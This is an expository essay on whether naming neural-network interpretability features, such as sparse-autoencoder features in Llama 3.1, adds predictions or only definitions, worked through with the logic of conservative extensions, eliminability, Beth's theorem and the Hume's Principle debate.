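# Do named interpretability features add predictions, or only definitions? Conservative extensions and the features of neural networks

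## The question, and the ideas needed to ask it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, and researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. They often do this by naming a *feature*, which means calculating some quantity from the intermediate numbers and calling it by an ordinary word, such as "coffee" or "deception". Logicians have a strict standard for new names. A definition is *conservative* if every statement in the old vocabulary that can be proved with it can also be proved without it. A name that meets this standard adds no claim about the network that could be wrong, while a name that fails it may be informative but may also be false.

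The coffee case comes from Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt's *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). They examined the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. An existing tool computes roughly 32,000 quantities at layer 18 of the model's 32 layers, and they picked out number 9463. This quantity rises above zero on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage about a café, and on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the passage. A second language model had described it as "mentions of coffee and related terms".

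Suppose a researcher already has every intermediate number at layer 18 and the formula for quantity 9463, and now decides to call that quantity "coffee". Does the name let the researcher conclude anything new? It may not, since "coffee is on" may just be a short way of saying that a certain sum exceeds a certain threshold. But people who read such a name usually also expect the quantity to rise on the next text about lattes, and they may suppose that the network has a concept of coffee and uses it when it writes. These expectations can fail. Ronge and colleagues found another quantity, number 30028 at layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", that also rises on the word "coffin", apparently because it tracks the letters "coff". Someone using the formula would have predicted that rise, but someone relying on the label would have wrongly expected none.

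### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network is a sequence of layers, and in the simplest kind each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer before by a fixed weight, adds up the products, adds a fixed offset, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Training sets the weights and offsets.

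The *activations* of a layer are the numbers that the network computes there for a given input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines the activations at layer zero as the input itself, and those at each later layer as a fixed function of the activations at the previous layer. Anyone who has the weights and the input can therefore compute every activation exactly. But the result is a list of thousands of raw numbers, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that a human reader cannot make sense of them directly.

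Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate list of activations for each token. Their layers contain other components besides neurons, and every component adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. The coffee quantity comes from the residual stream after layer 18.

Early interpretability researchers named individual neurons, but many neurons were hard to name because they responded to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons, so each thing corresponds to its own combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in many combinations.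 If that is right, the quantities worth naming are weighted sums over a whole layer, and researchers have to find the weights.

Several groups now dispute the premise. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 single neurons almost fully account for how Llama 3.1 makes verbs agree with their subjects, which is as compact as an account built from learned combinations. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, treating positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's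 interpretability team, which produced much of the early work on learned features, has moved away from decomposing whole networks into components. This work bears on which quantities deserve names, but the question of what a name adds applies to neurons too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, write short descriptions for single neurons, and a neuron with a description is as much a named quantity as a weighted sum with one.

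### Probes and sparse autoencoders

"Feature" has never had a settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considered three, one of which counts any function of the input as a feature, but did not commit to any of them. For a question about definitions, it is best to use the word in its plainest sense, to mean a quantity that a researcher computes from activations with a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

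A *probe* is a simple classifier for a category the researcher chooses in advance. To build one for coffee, the researcher collects texts about coffee and texts about other things, records the activations on each, and searches for weights and an offset that make the weighted sum of the activations, plus the offset, positive on the coffee texts and negative on the rest.

With a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, the order is reversed. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions taken from a large set, and nobody tells it what any direction should stand for. It has two parts. Write **a** for the list of activations at one layer. The *encoder* computes each feature from **a** as a weighted sum plus an offset, passed through ReLU:

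fᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **a** + bᵢ)

Here **w**ᵢ is the list of weights for feature i and bᵢ is its offset. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the activations from the features. It starts from a fixed baseline **c** and adds each feature's own direction **d**ᵢ, multiplied by the value of that feature:

**â** = **c** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ

The difference between **a** and **â** is the *reconstruction error*. Training makes this error small while also penalising large feature values, so most features are exactly zero on any given input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were above zero on an average token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the real ones, leaving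 up to about a third in the reconstruction error.

An SAE feature is at first only a number in a list. Its *label*, the word or phrase meant to convey what the feature stands for, is added later. Nobody can read millions of features by hand, so a second language model usually writes the labels. It receives samples of text on which the feature was high and writes a short description, which researchers can then score by how well it predicts the feature on other text. In the Llama case, o4-mini wrote the labels. Ronge and colleagues point out that such a label is based only on when the feature is high, not on what the feature does to the network's output. They also cite Anthropic researchers who recommend treating such labels as hypotheses.

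Many features can share one label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had annotated in two small language models. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 of them, spread over 18 layers. Each of these features has a different formula, so the formula cannot be what the label contributes.

### A layer with two neurons

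Real layers are too large to reason about on paper, so take a layer with two neurons whose activations, a₁ and a₂, always lie between 0 and 1. Define one feature on it:

f = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

This is an encoder formula with both weights equal to 1 and an offset of −1. The predicate N is true of an input exactly when f exceeds 0. Three inputs show how it works.

| Input | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ + a₂ − 1 | f | N |
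|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | true |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | false |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | false |

Inputs A and B have the same a₁ but differ on N, so the first neuron alone does not determine whether N holds. N is false for B because f is exactly 0 there, and N requires f to exceed 0. B and C have the same value of f although their activations are quite different.

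### Theories, models and definitions

A *vocabulary* is a set of symbols. For the two-neuron layer, the base vocabulary, which we have before naming any features, consists of a₁, a₂ and the symbols of ordinary arithmetic. A *theory* is a set of statements that someone takes as given. The base theory might contain arithmetic and the statement that, for every input x, both a₁(x) and a₂(x) lie between 0 and 1. A *theorem* is anything that follows from the theory by logic alone. For example, it is a theorem that a₁(x) + a₂(x) never exceeds 2, but the theory doesn't imply that some input brings the sum above 1.

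Logicians show that a statement is not a theorem of a theory by describing a situation in which the theory is true and the statement is false. A situation in which every statement of a theory is true is called a *model* of the theory, a use of the word unrelated to language models. One model of the base theory contains the three inputs in the table. Another contains a single input on which both activations are 0. No sum exceeds 1 in that model, so "some input brings the sum above 1" is not a theorem of the base theory. If the base theory also included the recorded activations of input A, the second situation would no longer be a model of it, and the statement would become a theorem. What follows from "the activations alone" therefore depends on which facts about the activations the theory includes.

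A definition adds a symbol to the vocabulary. The standard form, which *Morita Equivalence* (2015) sets out for predicates, is a statement that the new predicate holds of a thing if and only if some condition in the old vocabulary holds of it. This is an *explicit definition*. Since f exceeds 0 exactly when a₁ + a₂ exceeds 1, the explicit definition of N is:

for every input x, N(x) if and only if a₁(x) + a₂(x) > 1

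The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates stipulative definitions, which give a term a meaning regardless of how anyone used it before, from descriptive ones, which have to fit existing usage. If someone stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, then raimexes are certainly rational, but nobody has learned anything about any creature. Logicians ask that a stipulation be conservative and that it satisfy *eliminability*, which means that every statement using the new symbol has a provably equivalent statement without it. A descriptive definition can also fail by not matching existing usage. For example, a philosopher's definition of "knowledge" has to fit what people already call knowledge, so a single counterexample is an objection to it.

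### Four things that naming a feature can mean

The researcher who calls a quantity "coffee" may be doing any or all of four things, and what the name adds may be different for each.

At minimum, a researcher who names a feature stipulates a formula for it. N is shorthand for the condition that a₁ + a₂ exceeds 1, and any other letter would have worked as well. An SAE encoder defines each feature in the same way, but with thousands of weights instead of two.

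Calling the feature "coffee" adds a prediction, although it also looks like stipulation. People can already tell which texts mention coffee without looking at activations. Suppose the label means that N is true of exactly those inputs that mention coffee. Given a new text about coffee, a researcher can then predict that a₁ + a₂ will exceed 1 before anyone runs the network. The formula alone yields no such prediction. Joshi and colleagues hold that the usual evidence for a label supports only the claim that the description predicts when the feature is above zero on new text.

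The decoder comes with a further claim, that activations are built from features. This claim is easy to refute in the two-neuron layer. Inputs B and C both have f = 0, so a decoder with this one feature must return the same pair of numbers for both, whatever baseline and direction the researcher picks. But their real activations are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5). A larger set of features gives a closer fit, but not an exact one. Joshi and colleagues stress that even if the fit is very close, some other set might fit equally well. Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, though they thought that finding similar features in different networks suggested that features are more than a convenient description.

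Finally, the name "the coffee feature" often implies that the network itself uses the feature. Suppose the next layer of the small network depends on a₁ but not on a₂. N is as well defined as before and might match the coffee texts perfectly, but a change in a₂ can switch N from true to false without changing the output. Joshi and colleagues make the same point with refusal, a language model's declining to answer. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, since something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal. To learn more, the researcher has to change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues had already tested the two questions separately in 2024, first checking whether a concept was present whenever its feature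 was active, and then whether altering the feature changed the network's behaviour in a relevant way.

The answers differ for the "coff" feature in Llama 3.1. Its formula is well defined, but "references to coffee" is a poor label for it. The feature does still influence the network's output. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, and Llama continued with text about a coffin. When they forced the feature strongly downwards, Llama wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

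## Conservativeness, eliminability and the translation of defined symbols

The predicate N from the two-neuron layer is shorthand for the condition that a₁ + a₂ exceeds 1. Logicians have two tests for whether a new symbol is only shorthand, and they have proved that every explicit definition passes both. The proof gives a mechanical rule for removing the new symbol, so any question about whether a statement about N follows becomes a question about a₁ and a₂.

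### The two criteria

Adding a new symbol and a statement D about it to a base theory T gives the theory T + D. D is conservative over T if T already proves every statement in the base vocabulary that T + D proves. This form of the criterion is syntactic because it refers only to proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a stronger, semantic form, which requires every model of T to have an expansion that is a model of T + D. An *expansion* keeps the model's objects and its interpretation of every old symbol, and adds only an interpretation of the new one. A definition that meets the semantic criterion does not rule out any situation that T allowed.

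In first-order logic, where "every" and "some" range over objects but not over properties of objects, the semantic form implies the syntactic one, but not the reverse. For example, we can add to the usual axioms of arithmetic a new name c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on. Any single proof uses only finitely many of these, and every model of arithmetic contains a number large enough to satisfy those few, so the new axioms add no theorems in the old vocabulary. Yet the ordinary natural numbers have no expansion in which all the new axioms are true, because no natural number is larger than all the others.

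The semantic form is useful for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Isabelle/HOL lets its users give one symbol different definitions for different types of object, so a new definition can affect symbols already in use. *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2021) gives a machine-checked proof that these definitions are still conservative in the sense that symbols that do not depend on the new definition can keep their old interpretation.

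The second criterion, eliminability, requires every statement in the extended vocabulary to be provably equivalent, in T + D, to a statement in the base vocabulary. This criterion is needed because a conservative definition, which proves nothing new about the old symbols, can still leave the use of the new symbol open.

*Busting a Myth about Leśniewski and Definitions* (Urbaniak and Hämäri, 2012) argues that it is a mistake to credit the two criteria to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski, as textbooks often do and as Patrick Suppes did in the Handbook of Metaphysics and Ontology's *Definition II* (1991). Urbaniak and Hämäri know of no text by Leśniewski, published or unpublished, that discusses the criteria. His logical theories allow creative definitions, and his well-known rules of definition restrict only the form that a definition may take. Among Polish logicians of the 1920s and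 1930s, Łukasiewicz and Ajdukiewicz are better candidates for the credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* reports that Gottlob Frege applied both criteria in 1879 and that Pascal's seventeenth-century account of definitions already contained eliminability.

### Normal forms

The easiest way to meet both criteria is to write the definition in *normal form*. There is one form for each kind of symbol:

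predicate: H(x₁, …, xₙ) if and only if φ(x₁, …, xₙ)

name: a = x if and only if ψ(x)

function: f(x₁, …, xₙ) = y if and only if χ(x₁, …, xₙ, y)

In each case the right-hand side must not contain the new symbol or any free variables (variables that no "every" or "some" governs) beyond those on the left. A predicate definition needs nothing more. For a name, T must also prove that exactly one thing satisfies ψ. For a function, T must also prove that for every choice of x₁, …, xₙ, exactly one y satisfies χ.

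N is a predicate, so its definition is acceptable even if N holds of every input or of none. The feature f is a function, and its normal form is f(x) = y if and only if either a₁(x) + a₂(x) > 1 and y = a₁(x) + a₂(x) − 1, or a₁(x) + a₂(x) ≤ 1 and y = 0. It follows by arithmetic that exactly one y fits each x. But suppose a researcher wants to define a name, m, for "the input on which f is highest". The bounds on a₁ and a₂ do not imply that there is exactly one such input, since two inputs might tie. The researcher can't define m this way until the base theory contains enough facts about particular inputs.

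The same condition blocks the medieval philosopher Anselm's proof that God exists, which relies on defining God as the greatest being that anyone could conceive of. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in classical logic this definition is legitimate only if exactly one thing fits the description, so it cannot be used to prove that something does.

If T proves that something satisfies ψ, but not that only one thing does, a researcher can still add a name m with the axiom ψ(m). Every model of T contains at least one object that satisfies ψ, and letting m name any such object expands the model to one of the new theory, so the axiom is conservative. But m need not be eliminable, because different choices of object can make different statements about m true.

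The usual definition of division has a related problem. It states that y/x = z if and only if y = x · z, provided x is not 0, so it gives no way to eliminate the division sign from "0/0 = 2". Mathematicians can exclude such expressions from the language, or they can stipulate that anything divided by 0 is 0 and accept some odd theorems. Carnap's reduction pairs specify when a term applies, but only under certain test conditions, so they also give no general way to eliminate the term.

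A definition can be acceptable without being in normal form. In first-order logic, any definition that meets both criteria is equivalent to one in normal form, even if it looks circular. For example, textbooks define exponentiation by two equations, x⁰ = 1 and xⁿ⁺¹ = xⁿ · x, and the second uses exponentiation itself. Andréka and Németi (2014), in *Definability Theory Course Notes*, remove the circularity by describing the whole calculation at once. In their definition, z = xʸ if and only if there is a finite sequence that starts with 1, multiplies by x at each step, and reaches z after y steps. Addition and multiplication are enough to encode any finite sequence as a single number, so "there is a sequence" becomes "there is a number", and the right-hand side contains no exponents.

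### Why an explicit definition proves nothing new

Let T be any first-order theory, and let D be the statement that, for every x, N(x) if and only if φ(x), where N is a new predicate. Since φ contains only old symbols, any model M of T determines which objects satisfy it. Let N hold of exactly those objects. Then D is true, and every statement in T is still true, since none of them contains N. So every model of T has an expansion that is a model of T + D, which is the semantic form of conservativeness. In the expansion of the model with the three inputs from the earlier table, N holds of A but not of B or C.

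The syntactic form follows. Suppose T + D proves some statement S in the base vocabulary, but T does not. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a first-order theory proves every statement that is true in all its models, so T must have a model in which S is false. We can expand that model as before, and S stays false because it doesn't mention N. But the expanded model is a model of T + D, which proves S, so S must also be true in it. This is a contradiction, so T proves S. The argument for names and functions is the same, except that the existence and uniqueness condition guarantees an object for the new symbol to pick out.

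The translation, which Andréka and Németi write tr, removes N from any statement as follows:

1. Replace N(x) with φ(x), and do the same for N applied to any other variable.
2. Leave every other simple statement, such as a₁(x) > 0, as it is.
3. For a compound statement, translate the parts and keep the structure: tr(not S) is not tr(S), tr(S or R) is tr(S) or tr(R), and tr(for some x, S) is for some x, tr(S).

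Logicians can write "and", "if" and "every" in terms of "not", "or" and "some", so these rules cover every statement.

Applying the first rule sometimes requires renaming a variable. Suppose "x is beaten" means that some input y has a₁(y) > a₁(x). Replacing x with y to translate "y is beaten" gives "some input y has a₁(y) > a₁(y)", which is never true. Renaming the inner variable first gives the correct translation, "some input z has a₁(z) > a₁(y)".

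The definition D implies that S and tr(S) are equivalent, for every S in the extended vocabulary. It follows that

T + D proves S if and only if T proves tr(S).

If T + D proves S, it also proves tr(S), because it proves that the two are equivalent. Since tr(S) is in the base vocabulary, T proves it too, by conservativeness. Conversely, if T proves tr(S), then so does T + D, which therefore proves S by the same equivalence.

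Consider the statement "whenever N holds, a₁ exceeds 0", or more formally:

for every input x, if N(x) then a₁(x) > 0

Its translation is:

for every input x, if a₁(x) + a₂(x) > 1 then a₁(x) > 0

To prove it, suppose that a₁(x) + a₂(x) > 1. Then a₁(x) > 1 − a₂(x). In the base theory, a₂(x) is at most 1, so 1 − a₂(x) is at least 0, and a₁(x) is therefore greater than 0. The original statement follows from the upper bound on a₂, although it looked like a discovery about N.

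Translation also shows when a claim about N does not follow from T + D. "Whenever N holds, a₁ exceeds 0.1" translates to "whenever a₁ + a₂ exceeds 1, a₁ exceeds 0.1". This is false in a model of T with one input, on which a₁ is 0.05 and a₂ is 1. So T doesn't prove the translation, and T + D doesn't prove the original claim.

### Statements that look like definitions

Suppes's entry in the Handbook of Metaphysics and Ontology gives an example of a creative statement that looks harmless. The base theory has one operation, ∘, and one axiom, x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z. If we introduce a name e by stipulating that x ∘ e = x for every x, it follows that some y satisfies x ∘ y = x for every x. This consequence uses only the old symbol, but the base theory doesn't prove it, because the positive whole numbers with addition satisfy the axiom and no positive number leaves every x unchanged when added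 to it. The proposed definition therefore adds the claim that an identity element exists.

A stray free variable does more damage. Suppose someone adds the following to ordinary arithmetic:

R(x) if and only if x + y = 0

In the definition R(x) ↔ x + y = 0, the variable y appears only on the right, and by the usual convention the definition must hold for every y. So if x + y = 0 for even one y, then R(x) is true, and if R(x) is true, then x + y = 0 for every y. Since 1 + (−1) = 0, R(1) is true. It follows that 1 + 5 = 0, which is a contradiction.

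A researcher could make this mistake by forgetting to choose a threshold. Suppose the definition is "x is on if and only if a₁(x) > t", with no value given for t, so that it applies to every t. Every activation in the two-neuron layer exceeds −1, so taking t = −1 makes every input on. The definition then implies that a₁(x) exceeds every number, including 2, which contradicts the base theory, where a₁(x) never exceeds 1.

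### How the two criteria come apart

A statement can meet eliminability but not conservativeness. One example stipulates that N(x) holds if and only if a₁(x) + a₂(x) > 1, and that N holds of at least one input. The first part still lets us replace N wherever it occurs. The second part translates into "some input brings the sum above 1", which does not follow from the bounds on a₁ and a₂. A researcher does the same by including in a feature's definition the claim that some text activates it.

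The circular statement "R(x) if and only if R(x)" is conservative, since it is a truth of logic and proves nothing new, but it gives no way to eliminate R.

A more important example is a truth predicate for arithmetic. Logicians assign a number to each sentence of arithmetic, so that statements about numbers can also serve as statements about sentences. We then add a new predicate Tr and, for every sentence ψ of the old language with number s, the axiom that Tr(s) if and only if ψ. For example, Tr holds of the number of "2 + 2 = 4" if and only if 2 + 2 = 4. These axioms, called the Tarski biconditionals, are conservative because in any model of arithmetic we can let Tr hold of exactly the numbers of the sentences true in that model.

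But Tr is not eliminable. If it were, some formula θ(x) of ordinary arithmetic would be equivalent to Tr(x), and arithmetic would prove, for each sentence ψ with number s, that θ(s) if and only if ψ. Arithmetic also has a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to "θ does not hold of the number of λ". Arithmetic would then prove that θ holds of this number if and only if it does not, which is a contradiction. When s is the number of a particular sentence ψ, Tr(s) can be translated as ψ itself. But no formula of arithmetic translates Tr(x) when x is a variable, as it is in a statement that all sentences of some kind are true.

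Adding a conservative symbol to a theory can make it impossible for an algorithm to determine which statements belong to the theory. Such an algorithm exists for the first-order theory of the real numbers, but Andréka and Németi point out that none exists after adding a single predicate R with no axioms. Nothing new about the real numbers follows, but R makes it possible to write statements that begin "if R holds of 0, and of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then …". These statements can encode questions about whole-number solutions of equations that no algorithm can answer in general.

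### Padoa's method and Beth's theorem

People sometimes try to fix a symbol's meaning with axioms instead of a necessary and sufficient condition. Such axioms are an *implicit definition* if, in every model of the base theory, exactly one interpretation of the new symbol satisfies them. In 1900 the logician Alessandro Padoa presented a method for showing that a symbol has no definition in terms of the others. The method is to find two models with the same objects that agree on every old symbol but disagree on the new one. If the new symbol had an explicit definition, the old symbols would determine it, and the two models could not disagree.

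Suppes gives the example of a small theory of preference with two symbols, one for strict preference and one for indifference. Under its axioms, both relations are transitive, and for any x and y exactly one of three things is true: the person is indifferent between them, prefers x, or prefers y. Suppose there are two options, 1 and 2, and the person is indifferent only between each option and itself. The person prefers 1 in one model and 2 in another. Both models satisfy the axioms, and indifference is the same in both, so preference cannot be defined in terms of indifference.

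Hodges (2007), in *Tarski on Padoa's method*, works through a less obvious application, an example of Lindenbaum's from 1926 about the points on a line. Suppose the old vocabulary can express only that a is as far from b as c is from d. These facts do not determine when one point lies between two others, because the points can be rearranged so that every equality of distances stays true but some point no longer lies between the same two others.

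Padoa also claimed the converse, that if no such pair of models exists then the symbol is definable. Hodges observes that Padoa's argument for this repeated his proof of the other direction with a few words changed, and that the claim is false in general. But Evert Beth proved in 1953 that it is true for first-order logic. *Beth's theorem* says that if the axioms and the old symbols together determine the new symbol in every model, then some formula in the old vocabulary explicitly defines it.

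The proof in Andréka and Németi begins with two copies of the axioms for a new predicate R, the second with R′ in place of R. Since the old symbols determine the predicate, the base theory and both sets of axioms together imply that if R holds of an object c, then R′ does too. Finitely many axioms are enough for this. The base theory, the axioms for R, and R(c) therefore jointly imply the statement "if the axioms for R′ are true, then R′(c)". By Craig's interpolation theorem (a different result from his theorem on removing theoretical terms), whenever one statement implies another, the first implies some third statement, written in their shared vocabulary, that implies the second. The shared vocabulary here contains neither R nor R′, so the third statement is a condition φ(c) in old symbols. Given the base theory and the axioms for R, R(c) implies φ(c). Given the axioms for R′, φ(c) implies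 R′(c). The two predicates differ only in name, so φ(c) also implies R(c) given the axioms for R, which makes φ an explicit definition of R.

Beth's theorem also fails in several other settings, including when only finite models are allowed. In chains of numbers 0, 1, 2, …, k where the only old symbol expresses "the next number", two axioms single out the even numbers: 0 is even, and each step switches between even and not even. For any particular k, an explicit definition can list the even numbers, but no single formula works for every k. If one did, it would also have to work in an infinite model containing a stretch of numbers that runs on forever in both directions. Shifting this stretch by one place leaves all facts about "the next number" unchanged but swaps the even numbers with the odd ones.

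It also fails in second-order logic, where "every" and "some" can range over properties as well as objects. All models of second-order arithmetic are copies of the ordinary natural numbers. There are only countably many formulas but uncountably many sets of natural numbers, so some set X has no formula that defines it. Hodges adds a predicate R with one axiom for each number n: R(n) if n is in X, and not R(n) otherwise. These axioms determine R completely, so we cannot use Padoa's method to find two models that disagree about R, yet R has no explicit definition. The example needs infinitely many axioms, since Andréka and Németi show that in full second-order logic any finite implicit definition has an explicit equivalent.

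They also show that the theorem fails for languages limited to a fixed number of variables, if that number is three or more. An explicit definition may need more variables than the axioms it replaces.

### The dispute over Hume's Principle

Neo-Fregeans, chiefly Bob Hale and Crispin Wright, regard *Hume's Principle* as a stipulation that implicitly defines the phrase "the number of", although it meets neither criterion. According to the principle, the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs correspond one to one. Frege showed, in essence, that the axioms of arithmetic follow from this principle and second-order logic. If the neo-Fregeans are right, arithmetic follows from logic and definitions.

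The principle is clearly creative, because it implies that there are infinitely many objects. It assigns the number zero to the things that are not identical to themselves, one to the things identical to zero, two to the things identical to zero or one, and so on without end, and these numbers are all different. Mackereth and Avigad (2022), in *Two-Sorted Frege Arithmetic Is Not Conservative*, express the infinity of objects in the vocabulary of pure logic, as the statement that the universe has a one-to-one mapping into itself that leaves something out. Second-order logic alone does not prove this statement.

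George Boolos objected that a definition should not be able to do this. In *Is Hume's Principle Analytic?*, he agreed with Wright that Frege's derivation is interesting, but did not agree that the principle is true by virtue of meaning. He asked "what guarantee have we that every concept has a number?" and compared the principle to "the present King of France is a royal", which is safe to assert only if there is such a king. He also found a principle of the same form that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's Principle, a conflict that can't arise between two conservative definitions.

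Wright (1999), in *Is Hume's Principle Analytic?*, replies that the principle yields no objects unless one first supplies a truth for its right-hand side. For zero, this is the logical truth that the things not identical to themselves correspond one-to-one with themselves. On Wright's view, to say that zero exists is to redescribe this correspondence, so no further fact needs a guarantee. He compares this to the directions of lines. If "the direction of a is the direction of b" just means that a and b are parallel, and someone grants that a line is parallel to itself, it is unclear what they would be asking if they still wondered whether the line has a direction.

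Hale and Wright accept that Hume's Principle isn't conservative in the usual sense, and ask only that it be Field-conservative, which means roughly that it must not prove anything new about objects other than numbers. Mackereth and Avigad prove that it fails this test too, if the test concerns what can be proved. It may still pass a test stated in terms of models. *Neo-logicism and Conservativeness* defends a version that treats numbers as a separate sort of object, and argues that this version is conservative in the semantic sense though not in the deductive one. The two senses can differ because second-order logic, on its standard interpretation, has no complete system of proof. A new principle may therefore prove a statement that was already true in every model of the old axioms but that those axioms could not prove.

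Both sides agree that Hume's Principle can be used to prove new statements in the old vocabulary. They disagree about whether a stipulation with such consequences is ever legitimate, and the neo-Fregean case depends on the claim that talk of the new objects only redescribes old facts. Nobody in this debate thinks that stipulation can make an empirical claim true, such as the claim that Mercury is larger than Venus.

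### One theory in another's vocabulary

Two theories can have no symbols in common and still have the same content. They are *definitionally equivalent* if adding explicit definitions to each can produce the same larger theory. Andréka and Németi show that theories with no shared symbols are definitionally equivalent exactly when there are translations in both directions such that translating a statement there and back gives an equivalent statement.

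For the two-neuron layer, let s be the sum a₁ + a₂ and let d be the difference a₁ − a₂. These determine the activations, since a₁ = (s + d)/2 and a₂ = (s − d)/2. The bounds on the activations become the requirement that s + d and s − d both lie between 0 and 2. A theory in terms of s and d with these bounds is thus the old theory in different symbols, and N becomes s > 1. A theory with s alone is not equivalent to the old one, because s doesn't determine a₁. For example, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as activations of 0.5 and 0.5.

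Theories about quite different things can be equivalent. One example in Andréka and Németi is the usual first-order theory of arithmetic and a theory of finite sets built up from the empty set. In arithmetic, k can be defined to be a member of n if and only if the binary form of n has a 1 in place k, counting from the right and starting at 0. Eleven is 1011 in binary, so its members are 0, 1 and 3. Zero has no 1s, so it is the empty set. Definitions in the other direction recover addition and multiplication from membership.

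An *interpretation* of one theory in another is a weaker relation, because it requires a translation in only one direction. It translates the first theory's vocabulary into the second's, preserving the logical structure of statements, and the second theory must prove the translation of everything the first one proves. For example, a theory of ranking might have only two axioms: nothing outranks itself, and if x outranks y and y outranks z, then x outranks z. If we translate "x outranks y" as a₁(x) > a₁(y), the base theory of the two-neuron layer proves both translated axioms, but the ranking does not determine the values of a₁. Translating with a₂ instead would also work, so the existence of an interpretation does not show which quantity the ranking is about.

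Frege's derivation of arithmetic provides an interpretation of second-order arithmetic in second-order logic with Hume's Principle. Wright credits Boolos with showing that an interpretation also exists in the other direction, so if either theory is consistent, the other is too.

### The criteria depend on the base

Whether a definition is conservative or eliminable depends on the base language and theory. Suppes's statement that x ∘ e = x for every x is creative (not conservative) when the base theory's only axiom is that ∘ is associative. The axioms of group theory imply that exactly one element has this property, so over group theory the same statement is an acceptable definition of e.

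Whether a symbol can be explicitly defined depends on the vocabulary as well as the axioms. Exponentiation on the natural numbers can be explicitly defined from addition and multiplication. But if the only symbol is the one for "the next number", no formula defines addition. If one did, we could also define the even numbers as those of the form y + y, which the shifting argument rules out.

Suppose the base vocabulary for the two-neuron layer includes a₁ but not a₂. Inputs A and B have the same a₁ but differ on N. Swapping them would leave every fact about a₁ unchanged, so no condition on a₁ alone can define N. Adding a₂ back to the vocabulary restores N's explicit definition. Adding the claim that N holds of at least one input is no longer creative once the base theory includes the recorded activations of A.

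## The argument that a feature's formula adds nothing, and its dependence on the base theory

The explicit definition of N proves nothing new about a₁ and a₂, and N is a miniature version of the features that researchers compute in real networks. This suggests a general argument:

1. A feature is a function of activations.
2. The base language can express that function, so the feature has an explicit definition.
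3. Explicit definitions are conservative.
4. Therefore a feature's formula proves nothing new about activations.

Logicians have proved that explicit definitions are conservative, so anyone who thinks a feature's formula adds predictions must find a feature that isn't a function of activations, or one whose function the base language can't express. Such features exist, but a somewhat larger base vocabulary is enough to define them. A more awkward problem is that if the base theory is strong enough, almost anything a researcher might add is conservative, whether or not it is a definition.

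### Encoders and probes as explicit definitions

Write zᵢ(x) for the weighted sum **w**ᵢ · **a**(x) + bᵢ, before the encoder applies any further function to it. For a ReLU encoder, the definition of feature i has the same form as the earlier one for f:

fᵢ(x) = y if and only if either zᵢ(x) > 0 and y = zᵢ(x), or zᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and y = 0

Here zᵢ(x) abbreviates a sum with one term for each neuron, so the right-hand side contains only base symbols.

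ReLU encoders have a practical weakness, which is that the weighted sum is often slightly positive on inputs where the feature should be off. Lowering the offset removes these false alarms, but it also lowers the feature's value on the inputs where it should be on. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid this trade-off by giving each feature its own positive threshold θᵢ. Their JumpReLU encoder sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves larger values as they are:

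fᵢ(x) = y if and only if either zᵢ(x) > θᵢ and y = zᵢ(x), or zᵢ(x) ≤ θᵢ and y = 0

With a threshold of 0.3, the feature on the two-neuron layer is on exactly when a₁ + a₂ exceeds 1.3, and its value on input A is still 0.7. Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat the case where zᵢ equals the threshold as a matter of convention, which is harmless in their training calculations because those average over many inputs. An explicit definition has to settle the case, or no unique y will fit.

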